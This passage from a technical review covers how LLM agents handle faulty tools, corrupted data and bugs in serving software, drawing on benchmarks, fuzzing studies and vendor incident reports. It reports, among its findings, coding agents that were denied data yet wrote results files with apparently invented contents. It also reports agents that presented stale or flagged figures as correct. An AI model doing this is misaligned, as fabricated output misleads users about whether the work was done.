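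Chen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their Qwen3-4B completed 33.8% of tasks when a tool returned factual errors, but only 12.4% after timeouts and 6.2% after server errors. One reason is that explicit errors stopped the tool from running, while silent faults let it run and changed only its reply. A tool meant to cancel an order would still cancel it under a silent fault but not under a server error, so the agent would be more likely to pass a check of the final records under the silent fault. A task could also contain several faults, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one type.

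The two results conflict less than they appear to. Silent faults are harder to detect, but how much they reduce success depends on whether the score measures what the agent did or what it reported.

### Bad data compared with broken tools

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, scored the agents' responses more directly. Their software records a clean run, then reruns the agent with the same tool results except for one altered result. The test has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. An agent passes if it handles the fault properly, for example by reporting a timeout instead of inventing a result.

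Mazumder and Lia tested four models, one of them in two harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the most scenarios, 105, and Llama 3.3 70B the fewest, 77. All five configurations did worst on data-quality faults, such as stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results. Together, they passed 95 of 200 scenarios with these faults, compared with 184 of 200 with execution faults, such as timeouts and refused permissions.

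In one scenario, the task was to give India's current population. The tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, with the year attached, instead of the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Three of the five configurations presented the old figure as current.

This supports Kraishan's main finding with different models, tasks and scoring. However, Mazumder and Lia wrote all the data-quality scenarios but adapted most of the execution faults from another benchmark. The data-quality scenarios may simply be harder, so the exact size of the gap means little.

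### Model size and agent software

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the mixture of faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on real bug reports, whereas most testers choose their own. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public projects that connect tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A model sorted the reported failures by type and duration. Of the failures it could classify, 71.2% were explicit errors and 91.3% were permanent. The true share of permanent faults is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening than one that goes away.

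They then injected this mixture into 25 tasks, using two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and three agent frameworks. A judge's average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Some of this fall may have been unavoidable, because a permanently broken tool can make part of a task impossible.

The larger model kept no larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, since the margin of error was wide enough to hide a moderate benefit. Chen and colleagues' results suggest it can matter a great deal. Without faults, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B each completed about 72% of one set of retail tasks. With faults, the smaller model's completion rate fell by 46.7 points and the larger model's by 14. These models also differed in their training, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a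 rule about size.

Iannillo and colleagues think the framework may matter more than the model. The LangChain framework lost the least performance, but its lead was barely significant. Its agents also made fewer tool calls and so encountered fewer faults, about two per run compared with nearly nine for the framework that came with the benchmark. Mazumder and Lia found no such effect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 96 scenarios in each of its two harnesses.

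An agent can also score high by avoiding the tools. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, the agent converted units from memory, and the judge gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. In 12% of the runs that should have had faults, no fault occurred, often because the agent called no tool.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports much milder effects for two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. With faults in roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls, agents completed 98.75% of runs when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75% when they were rate limits, which are errors returned when requests are sent too quickly. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is between one failure and five. The 8.8-point drop that Gupta highlights comes from rewording the tasks, not from faulty tools.

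Gupta also compared two ways of running an agent, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct is a loop of thinking, acting and reading the result, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its own failures. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52. The difference could be due to chance, but these results give no sign that the added review helped.

### The same error delivered differently

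In all of these tests, the agent reads about an explicit error in a message, and the harness determines where that message goes. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether the placement matters, using 13 open models and three kinds of error. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct it after a fixable mistake, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of access.

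When the error appeared in the tool's reply, as it usually does, five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. The same five models almost always responded correctly when Woo and colleagues removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note attached to the user's message.

Llama models did worse with this change. Llama 3.3 70B normally stopped after 95% of errors that it couldn't fix. When Woo and colleagues replaced the failed call with the note, it stopped after only 2%. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped after 100%. The model and the wording of the note were identical in the last two conditions, so a company that tests a model in one harness can't assume it will behave the same way in another.

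Woo and colleagues then built software that detects errors and adds the note automatically. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, it raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary faults, where Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 3% to 43%. The software identified errors well enough to give correct advice in only 29.8% of cases, so more accurate identification might raise success further.

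The software made no measurable difference on Kraishan's 24 tasks. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the outcome of a long task. The software also had little to improve, since timeouts and renamed parameters had hardly reduced recovery on those tasks.

In another test, a coding agent had to use a data service that refused access. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. In the remaining runs, the agent received no data but still wrote a results file, so it must have made up the contents. Twelve runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can turn an explicit error into a silent failure for the user.

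### Why the numbers cannot be pooled

Suppose an agent has to write a total into the monthly report, but the tool returns a permission error every time, so the agent stops and tells the employee. The agent passes under Mazumder and Lia's rules. It also passes in ToolMaze, where, as Woo and colleagues point out, a model passes a test with a permanent fault by stopping. It would get no credit on Chen and colleagues' benchmarks because the task is incomplete. By Kraishan's measures, the agent detected the fault but failed to recover. An average of these results would have no clear meaning.

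| Study | Faults | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | One per trial | Same end state as a clean run | 39.9% to 60.4% with a fault, 63.3% without |
| Chen and colleagues | 40% chance per call, up to five, plus blocked tools | Completing the task | Worse in 69 of 70 comparisons |
| Mazumder and Lia | One altered response | Handling the fault properly | 92% for execution faults, 47.5% for data quality |
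| Iannillo and colleagues | Mostly permanent | A judge's score out of 10 | Down from 8.08 to 3.23 |
| Gupta | About 15% to 20% of calls | Correct final records | 93.75% to 98.75%, depending on the fault |
| Woo and colleagues, on ToolMaze | Explicit, temporary or permanent | Completing the task or, for permanent faults, stopping | Up 10.5 to 14.2 points with the added note |

The tests also differ in where they inject faults. AgentChaos, another test that Woo and colleagues describe, injects them into the connection between the agent and the hosted model rather than into the tools. In that test, success fell by up to 50 points.

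Results for the same fault can differ widely between studies. Agents in Gupta's study completed nearly every task despite timeouts, while Qwen3-8B passed 3% of the ToolMaze tests that included temporary explicit errors. The models, task difficulty and success criteria all differed between the two studies, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the gap. A company choosing between two models needs to run both in the same test, preferably with its own tools and harness.

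The studies support comparing only the direction of their results. Kraishan, ToolMaze, and Mazumder and Lia all found that agents handle explicit errors better than bad data, and no study that measured detection found the opposite. The studies don't agree on model size, the choice of framework or the effect on completed tasks.

### Remedies

Retrying is the simplest remedy and works well for temporary faults. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to the Llama agent, its passes on timeouts rose from three out of ten to all ten. Retries didn't help with stale data, where passes went from four to three, because asking again returns the same old figure. Retrying can also do harm by repeating actions. In Dip and colleagues' tests, an agent whose harness sent every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average. A timeout doesn't prove that a payment failed,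 so the harness should check whether it went through before paying again.

Developers can also train models to recover from faults. PALADIN, a project that Kraishan describes, trained agents on examples of tools failing, and their recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86%. The faults were execution errors, so the result is weak evidence of how agents handle plausible wrong values. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by rewarding it for completing tasks despite faults. On retail tasks it hadn't seen, its success rate rose from 20.1% to 26.4%. Without this training, advice about which tools could replace each other and when to retry raised the rate to 36.9%. Training and advice together raised it to 40.8%.

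The advice is more practical than training for users of third-party models, who usually can't retrain them. But it included a running estimate of how often each tool recovered, which Chen and colleagues updated after every task using the benchmark's pass-or-fail result. A company would need another way to know which tasks had succeeded. The advice also slightly lowered success when tools returned factual errors, whereas training helped.

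For silent faults, the best evidence concerns automatic consistency checks. Dip and colleagues asked agents how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions, while the catalogue's software silently mishandled the request, for instance by ignoring a condition. The reply was a single number, so the agent couldn't spot the fault by reading it. Their harness, SilentGuard, sends extra queries that must add up:

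N(large and German) + N(large and not German) = N(large)

Here N is the number of orders that the service reports. If there are 300 large orders and the service ignores the condition about Germany, all three queries return 300, so the two parts add up to 600 instead of 300. The harness can detect this error without having the right answer.

What the harness does next turned out to matter more than the check. The table gives the averages for seven open models.

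| Response to silent faults | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| A checklist in the prompt | 72.3% |
| A warning when the check fails | 70.1% |
| A warning, plus permission to say that the count is unknown | 18.2% |
| Withholding the number | 1.7% |

The checklist result agrees with Kraishan's failed prompt. The warning result is more surprising, because Kraishan attributes the weakness to agents not noticing a fault, and these agents had been told about it. In another version of the test, a judge model saw the results of the extra queries and flagged the suspect counts, but the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those runs. Agents seem to have two weaknesses. They often miss a silent fault when nothing draws attention to it, and many still give a number after being alerted to a fault, unless the prompt allows them not to.

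Newer commercial models had the same problem. Without protection, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulted runs, more than the average open model. A warning cut this to 11.3%, but two other GPT-5.6 models given the same warning were still wrong more than half the time. Withholding the number kept the rate of wrong answers at 1.4% or less for all three.

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. Under faults, it also reduced the open models' correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check can only find faults that break its arithmetic, and it reduced wrong answers less on six new kinds of fault, from 61.1% to 24.5%. It did raise correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5% on real public databases with one mistake planted in the documentation, but a much simpler check, which rejects any parameter that the database doesn't list, did just as well.

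Dip and colleagues estimate the trade-off for a service where a quarter of the calls are faulty. An unprotected agent would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of its answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of its answers would be wrong. An office that files its totals automatically should probably accept fewer answers in exchange for fewer errors, while one whose staff check every figure might prefer more answers.

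## Failures in the serving software: fuzzing and incident reports

A company can deliberately break its own tools to test them, but it can't do this to the software that runs a hosted model, because that software belongs to the host. From outside, faults in this software are easy to mistake for the model's. What is known about them comes mostly from researchers who try to break private copies of open-source serving programs, such as vLLM and SGLang, and from the reports hosts sometimes publish about failures on their own servers.

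### Batching and the key-value cache

To produce each token, a graphics processor has to read the model's weights from its memory. Reading them separately for each customer would be wasteful, so the serving software groups requests from several customers into a batch and produces the next token for all of them together. In Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, a server running the open model Kimi K2.6 generated 137 tokens per second for a single request and a total of 1,558 for 32 requests at once. Each of the 32 customers would get only about 49 tokens per second, but the server produced 11 times as many tokens per second overall.

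The key-value cache saves work by storing numbers, called keys and values, that the model calculates for each token and needs again for every later token. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation before generating each new token. If two requests begin with the same text, such as an assistant's standing instructions, the second can reuse the keys and values already stored for that text. Memory is limited, so the software divides the cache into pages and gives a finished request's pages to a new request.

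This works only if the server accurately tracks which requests are using each page. If it reassigns a page too early, a request that still needs that page may continue with another request's numbers. The sales office could upload all 1,200 rows and still get a wrong total, and the text of its request would not explain the error.

### Bugs that users reported

In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 929 bugs in five serving programs ("inference engines"): llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They randomly sampled bug reports closed as of 1 December 2024 on each program's public GitHub page, then removed those that were questions or user mistakes. A few bugs had more than one symptom, so the symptom counts add up to 932.

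| Symptom | All bugs | Bugs while running a model |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 363 |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 121 |
| A feature fails | 107 | 93 |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 53 | 53 |
| Hang | 35 | 30 |
| Silent error | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 932 | 664 |

Over 35% of the bugs were not crashes, so a test that looks only for crashes would miss them. The share is higher for customers of a hosted model, at 45% of the bugs that occurred while the program was running a model. The first column also includes bugs in installing the program and converting model files, which the host has to deal with and which nearly always end in a crash.

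The "silent error" row covers only hidden defects in the code and cases like the one where llama.cpp converted a broken model file without a warning. Most wrong replies come under "unexpected output". Liu and colleagues looked more closely at 102 bugs that affected the generated text. The text was garbled in 37 of them, meaningless in 20, far too long or short in 15, and repetitive in 13. In the other 17, the output differed between setups that should have produced the same result.

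A person would notice most of these without knowing the right answer. A plausible wrong answer, such as a wrong total in a normal sentence, would appear only in the last group, and only if someone had compared two runs. Since people report the bugs they notice, the study probably undercounts such answers.

Concurrency (handling several requests at once) and cache management together accounted for less than 5% of the causes that Liu and colleagues identified. These bugs may be rare, but they may also be hard to report, because a user who can't reproduce a fault has little evidence to give the developers.

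### GRIEF: valid requests with bad timing

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIEF, a program that looks for such bugs directly. Unlike older fuzz tests, which send strange input, GRIEF sends valid requests and varies when they arrive and how they overlap.

Each GRIEF test input is a timed script, which might send one request, send another 40 milliseconds later and then cancel the first. GRIEF creates new scripts by shifting the times, adding or removing events, and joining parts of old scripts. It monitors the server's response times, memory use and cache activity, and keeps the scripts that strain the server so it can modify them further.

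The same prompt can appear word for word in many scripts, so a changed reply can't be due to a changed prompt. After each run, GRIEF checks for crashes, timeouts, stalls, very slow first tokens and altered replies. It treats anything it finds as only a suspected failure, because even a healthy server is sometimes slow.

### Telling a fault from a near tie

Altered replies are the hardest to judge because replies from a healthy server also vary, even at temperature zero. This is partly because batching can change the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding errors. A tiny rounding error can determine which of two almost equally likely tokens comes next.

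GRIEF therefore replays the suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. It then compares log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. It dismisses the difference as harmless if the original token is among the N most likely tokens in the replay and

Δ = log P(replay token) − log P(original token) < ε

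where ε is a small tolerance. Suppose N is 5, ε is 0.1 and the correct total is 94,310:

- The original reply was "The total is 94,310" and the replay says "The sum is 94,310". In the replay, "sum" had a probability of 41% and "total" 39%. Δ = ln 0.41 − ln 0.39 = 0.05, so this was a near tie.
- The original reply was "The total is 61,300" and the replay says "The total is 94,310". In the replay, the token "94" had a probability of 90% and "61" had 0.1%. Δ = ln 0.9 − ln 0.001 = 6.8, so GRIEF reports a fault.

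Zhao and colleagues made the rule cautious to avoid sending developers false reports. One drawback is that it checks only the first difference. If the original reply had been "The sum is 61,300" and the replay "The total is 94,310", a near tie between "sum" and "total" would lead GRIEF to dismiss the case without checking the number. GRIEF's count of altered replies is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

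### What GRIEF found in vLLM and SGLang

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each program, using a very small Qwen model so they could fit in many runs.

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or shared state | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The abstract reports 15 vulnerabilities, but the paper's table adds up to 13. Both give ten as confirmed, so that is the safer figure to use. Two of the bugs have entries in CVE, the public register of security flaws.

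Zhao and colleagues tested how corruption affects replies by giving a larger model, Qwen3-8B, school mathematics problems. They ran each problem ten times under each of three conditions: alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered one of the cache bugs. In one problem, a woman receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits, for a total of 87. Alongside the trigger, the model answered 63 in all ten runs, with fluent working that left out the 24. The answers alongside an ordinary request stayed stable, so sharing the server was not enough to cause the error.

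Replacing the trigger request's text with unrelated text did not change the corrupted replies at all. This suggests that the bug disturbed the other customer's calculation without leaking the trigger's text, which somewhat eases concerns about privacy but not about accuracy.

Another example is less convincing because the wrong number came from the scoring software. The model correctly worked out that some chickens needed 20 cups of feed, but the bug made it keep rechecking its answer until the reply was cut short. The scoring software then took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer.

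With eight clients sending ordinary requests to vLLM, the median wait for a first token was 12.1 milliseconds. Another client then sent valid but troublesome requests, one at a time, for 47 minutes. During that period, only 16 ordinary requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no errors, and speeds returned to normal when the troublesome requests stopped.

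In SGLang, a combination of individually valid requests crashed the server after a delay, so the log showed successful replies just before the crash. An engineer who assumed that the last request in the log was the cause would probably have been wrong.

These tests ran on the researchers' own machines, not on commercial services, which may use modified software, limit unusual requests or have fixed the bugs already. Fuzzing also deliberately searches for the combinations most likely to cause failures. The results are good evidence that valid traffic can cause these failures, but they don't show how often it does.

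### When other customers cause the failure

Suppose the company behind the spreadsheet assistant sends 1,000 damaged files to model A, and 50 of the requests time out. The damage may have disrupted the model or the software that reads its input. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a malformed setting made llama.cpp hang without a warning. But the timeouts could also come from another customer's traffic, in which case they aren't evidence of how A handles damaged files.

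Resending the failed files with their valid controls helps here, as it does with server errors, but wrong answers are harder to interpret than timeouts. The wrong answer of 63 appeared in every run because Zhao and colleagues repeated the same overlapping requests each time. On a hosted service, the surrounding traffic never repeats exactly, so the same bug would look like a language model's ordinary randomness.

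Testers can cause the problem themselves. A script that sends hundreds of files at once may fill the batches with its own requests, whereas sales office employees upload a file now and then. To learn what its customers will experience, a company should send requests at a realistic rate.

Hosts can also turn some silent failures into explicit ones. Cloudflare built a check that gives each page of the cache a tag and changes the tag whenever the page gets a new owner. Before reading a page, the server compares its tag with the expected one and aborts the request if they differ. In Cloudflare's measurements, the check reduced speed by less than 1%. The same bookkeeping error could therefore appear as an Abort on a server with the check and as a Silent failure on one without it. Cloudflare enables the check on only some deployments, and an outside tester couldn't easily tell which.

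### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The most detailed account of such failures in a commercial service is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which explains why some Claude models gave worse replies that August and September.

| Fault | What happened | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September, last platform on 18 September |
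| Corrupted output | Out-of-place tokens appeared, such as Thai characters in English replies | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus, to 2 September for Sonnet |
| Token selection | The server sometimes lost the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were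 affected far less.

The token selection fault is the closest to what GRIEF looks for. To save time, the server used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The quality of a reply could therefore depend on how many other requests were in the batch, and a prompt that failed once could work perfectly the next time. An earlier workaround for a related problem had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround in August.

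### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed them

Before fully releasing each change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and released the change to a small group. It says these evaluations were too noisy and didn't capture what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Similarly, Sehgal and colleagues' agent found the right culprit despite truncated tool results. Such cases get full marks on a test that scores only the final answer.

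A fault that affects few requests barely changes a model's average score. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, but only 40% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, its score would fall by about 0.3 points, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. If 16% were misrouted, the score would fall by 6.4 points. That drop would be easy to detect, but only if the test questions were routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

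Users' complaints were the better signal, but they were hard to use. The three faults had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked the increase to that day's routing change.

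### Reports from 2026

In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It again attributes the problems to three changes, but all of them were in the product around the model. Anthropic says the API that other companies use was unaffected. If so, a tester who sent prompts straight to the model would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code's users were getting worse results.

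In one change, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it announced inside the product and later reversed. Another change added an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm from this instruction, but after the complaints Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

The remaining change was a bug that created invalid input. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. To users, the assistant seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic to reproduce.

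The Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had a problem closer to GRIEF's findings. Users of its GLM-5 models were getting garbled and repetitive text during long programming tasks, according to OpenClawEco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, which summarizes the company's own report. Engineers couldn't reproduce the problem until they simulated heavy traffic. They traced it to the cache, where the server was reusing memory before earlier operations on it had finished and sometimes reading stored results before they had fully loaded.

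Zhipu AI detected garbled and repetitive replies by tracking how often its main model accepted predicted tokens. To speed up generation, its servers use a quick method to predict several tokens ahead, which the main model then accepts or rejects. Unusually few accepted tokens were a sign of garbled text, and unusually many were a sign of repetition. The server could then stop the reply without anyone judging its content. This probably works less well for detecting a single wrong number in an otherwise normal reply.

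### How far to trust a host's account

Usually only the host can tell which server handled a request or which change caused a fault. Its admissions are fairly credible because publishing them is embarrassing, but its reassurances deserve more caution. For example, Anthropic says that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, and outsiders can't check this. Repeated tests can show that replies have changed, but not why. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who appreciated the April report but didn't trust that Anthropic had fixed everything.

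That doubt has some basis. Anthropic's first notice about the 2025 faults, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, listed two bugs and described both as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of them. The full report on 17 September listed three bugs. This looks more like an investigation in progress than concealment, but anyone who relied on the first notice would have trusted Opus 3 too early.

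Published reports are also a poor basis for comparing hosts. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail, and in both years it published its reports after a wave of complaints. Faults that produce believable wrong answers attract fewer complaints than faults that put Thai characters in an English sentence, so they are less likely to lead to a report. Counting incidents would also penalise the hosts that disclose them.

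The 16% is the share of requests that went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, not the share that got wrong answers. Anthropic gives no comparable percentage for the other two faults. Testers who kept records can check them against the dates of the faults. Anyone who compared Sonnet 4 with another model on 31 August 2025, for example, should repeat the test, because the saved replies don't show which ones came from the wrong servers.

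## Tests of one model at different hosts

Because of Anthropic's routing fault, two customers could ask for the same model and get replies of different quality, depending on which server answered. With open-weight models, this can also happen between companies, because the developer publishes the weights and many hosts can offer the model under the same name. If the company behind the spreadsheet assistant picks such a model, it also has to pick a host, and a failure test at one host may not reliably predict how the model fails at another.

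### Settings that the host controls

Hosts that run identical weights still make many choices of their own. The table shows how some of these choices could affect the way the assistant handles the cut-off spreadsheet.

| What the host chooses | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Rounded weights slightly change the model's probabilities, so it might miss a clue such as a half-finished last line |
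| Prompt template, the pattern that joins instructions, conversation and tools into one text | A missing marker might make the model continue the employee's message instead of answering it |
| Output parser | The parser might discard a correct call to the code interpreter |
| Default instructions | A hidden instruction to be brief might remove the warning about missing rows |
| Sampling settings | More randomness might turn a reliable rejection into an occasional one |
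| Filters | One host might block the customers' names while another lets them through |

Rounding a model's weights to a lower precision, called quantization, saves hosts money by reducing the memory the model needs. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at four bits. Customers may not know when a host does this. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine hosts of Meta's Llama models, and only two of them disclosed optimisations that could change the replies. Together AI mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned a form of caching.

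Sampling settings can distort results even when nobody is cutting costs. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, investigated odd benchmark scores that users had reported for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it attributes a significant portion of them to the wrong sampling settings. Its own endpoint now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. (Top-p limits the model's choice to the most likely tokens, up to that combined probability.) A host that accepts other values could therefore give different results from the same weights.

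Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap*, a host's own account of launching Kimi K2.5, describes two more faults that testers could easily blame on the model. An overloaded system can return success codes that hide rate-limit failures. Software that requires fields in a fixed order can also fail when a model writes valid JSON in a different order.

### Moonshot's Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI built a test called the K2 Vendor Verifier because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently at different hosts and customers had no easy way to check, according to the company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The Verifier sends a host a fixed set of conversations, each with a list of available tools, and compares the host's replies with stored replies from Moonshot's own endpoint.

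The first measure is agreement on when to call a tool. Suppose that, in 100 conversations, Moonshot's endpoint calls a tool in 30. The host calls a tool in 32, including 25 of the same 30, so it has made seven extra calls and missed five. Its precision is 25 ÷ 32, or 78%, and its recall is 25 ÷ 30, or 83%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × shared calls ÷ (2 × shared calls + extra calls + missed calls) = 50 ÷ 62, or about 81%

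F1 excludes the 63 conversations in which neither endpoint called a tool. This is useful because a host that never called a tool would agree with Moonshot in 70 of the 100 conversations but have an F1 of zero.

The second measure is the share of the host's calls that fit the schema, the formal description of each tool and its parameters. If eight of the 32 calls leave out a required search term, the share is 75%. Neither measure accounts for whether the search term was sensible.

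EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a copy of the test in an open testing package, uses 2,000 conversations, half of the full set. Its rough pass mark is an F1 of 0.73. A perfect score is unrealistic because sampling varies from run to run. Even Moonshot's standard and "Turbo" endpoints differed slightly, with 1,286 and 1,301 tool calls in 4,000 requests.

Outside tests of Kimi K2 have been smaller. 16x Eval tested the model at seven hosts with one writing task and one coding task, and found significant differences in speed, quality and consistency. One host, Chutes, returned errors on every writing test, so 16x Eval left it out of the writing results.

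### From 218 valid calls to about 1,000

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running Kimi K2's published weights on vLLM, one of the open-source serving programs that GRIEF tested. The weights were the same ones that any host could download, but the first results were terrible.

| | Moonshot's endpoint | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
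| Calls that fit the schema | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Share that fit | 100% | 87.9% | 76.0% |
| F1 | Baseline | Not reported | 83.57% |

Many conversations that should have led to a tool call ended in ordinary text. The engineer built the full prompt separately and sent it to a more basic vLLM interface, so that vLLM didn't apply the template itself. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

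A Kimi prompt should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's code declares by name. Kimi's code accepted the option that adds this marker but didn't name it, so vLLM dropped the option without an error, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. Moonshot's team fixed this by declaring the option in the model's files, and the engineer also proposed a change to vLLM.

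The next fault affected conversations in which an earlier tool call had no text beside it. vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure. Kimi's template handled only plain text, so it printed the structure's code into the prompt. The serving software had therefore turned a customer's valid request into an invalid input. Moonshot's team changed the template to handle both forms.

The last fault was in the output parser. Kimi's tool calls should have identifiers such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2". The parser relied on the dot, so it discarded the whole call even when the rest was fine. According to Moonshot's team, the model tends to copy the shorter form from conversation histories that came from other systems. Moonshot's endpoint renames old identifiers before the model reads them, but the downloadable weights don't include this step.

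After the template fixes, the F1 score was 83.57%. The published precision and recall imply about 1,086 shared calls, 239 extra ones and 188 missed ones. (The article's text gives 971 valid calls instead of the table's 1,007, perhaps from a different run.)

The share of calls that fit the schema was higher in the first run, at 88%, because a server that rarely calls tools has few chances to make invalid calls. By that measure alone, the broken version would have looked better. Counting completed requests wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since 3,997 of the 4,000 finished in both runs.

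Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's endpoint has a component called the Enforcer, which prevents the model from generating the name of any tool the request doesn't offer. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Moonshot's perfect schema score therefore shows that its customers don't see such calls, but not that the model would never make them without the Enforcer.

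### Is the Verifier independent?

The test is not independent because Moonshot AI developed the model, supplied the baseline, and sells an endpoint that competes with the hosts it tests. In its announcement of new results, Moonshot also promotes its endpoint as delivering "a major performance boost" for tool calls.

The more important problem is that the F1 score rewards similarity to Moonshot's endpoint, whether or not that endpoint was right. If Moonshot's endpoint failed to look up an order when it should have, a host that looked it up would lose points. EvalScope also found broken JSON in a few old tool calls in the conversation histories, and its copy of the test repairs them before use. Repairing them is reasonable for checking normal operation, but it removes a small sample of naturally occurring invalid inputs.

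The test is still useful because Moonshot published the code and anyone can run it. In the vLLM case, two of the three fixes involved changes to Moonshot's own files, which is some reassurance that the test wasn't meant only to embarrass other hosts.

Moonshot has since added other checks. The version it released with Kimi K2.6 first tests whether a host enforces the limits on settings such as temperature. It then tests image reading, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers. The long answers can reveal cache bugs and damage from quantization that don't show up in short ones. Moonshot says the full workflow took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. That is practical for a host but a lot of work for a company that only wants a model to total spreadsheets.

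### Model equality testing

A tester can also compare two endpoints without deciding what a good reply is. Gao and colleagues collect many replies to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from a host, then test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. They measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. The distance between the sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

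distance = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

In a simplified example, two replies from the trusted copy match at 40% of positions on average, two replies from the host match at 60%, and a reply from the trusted copy matches one from the host at 45%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. If both sets of replies came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

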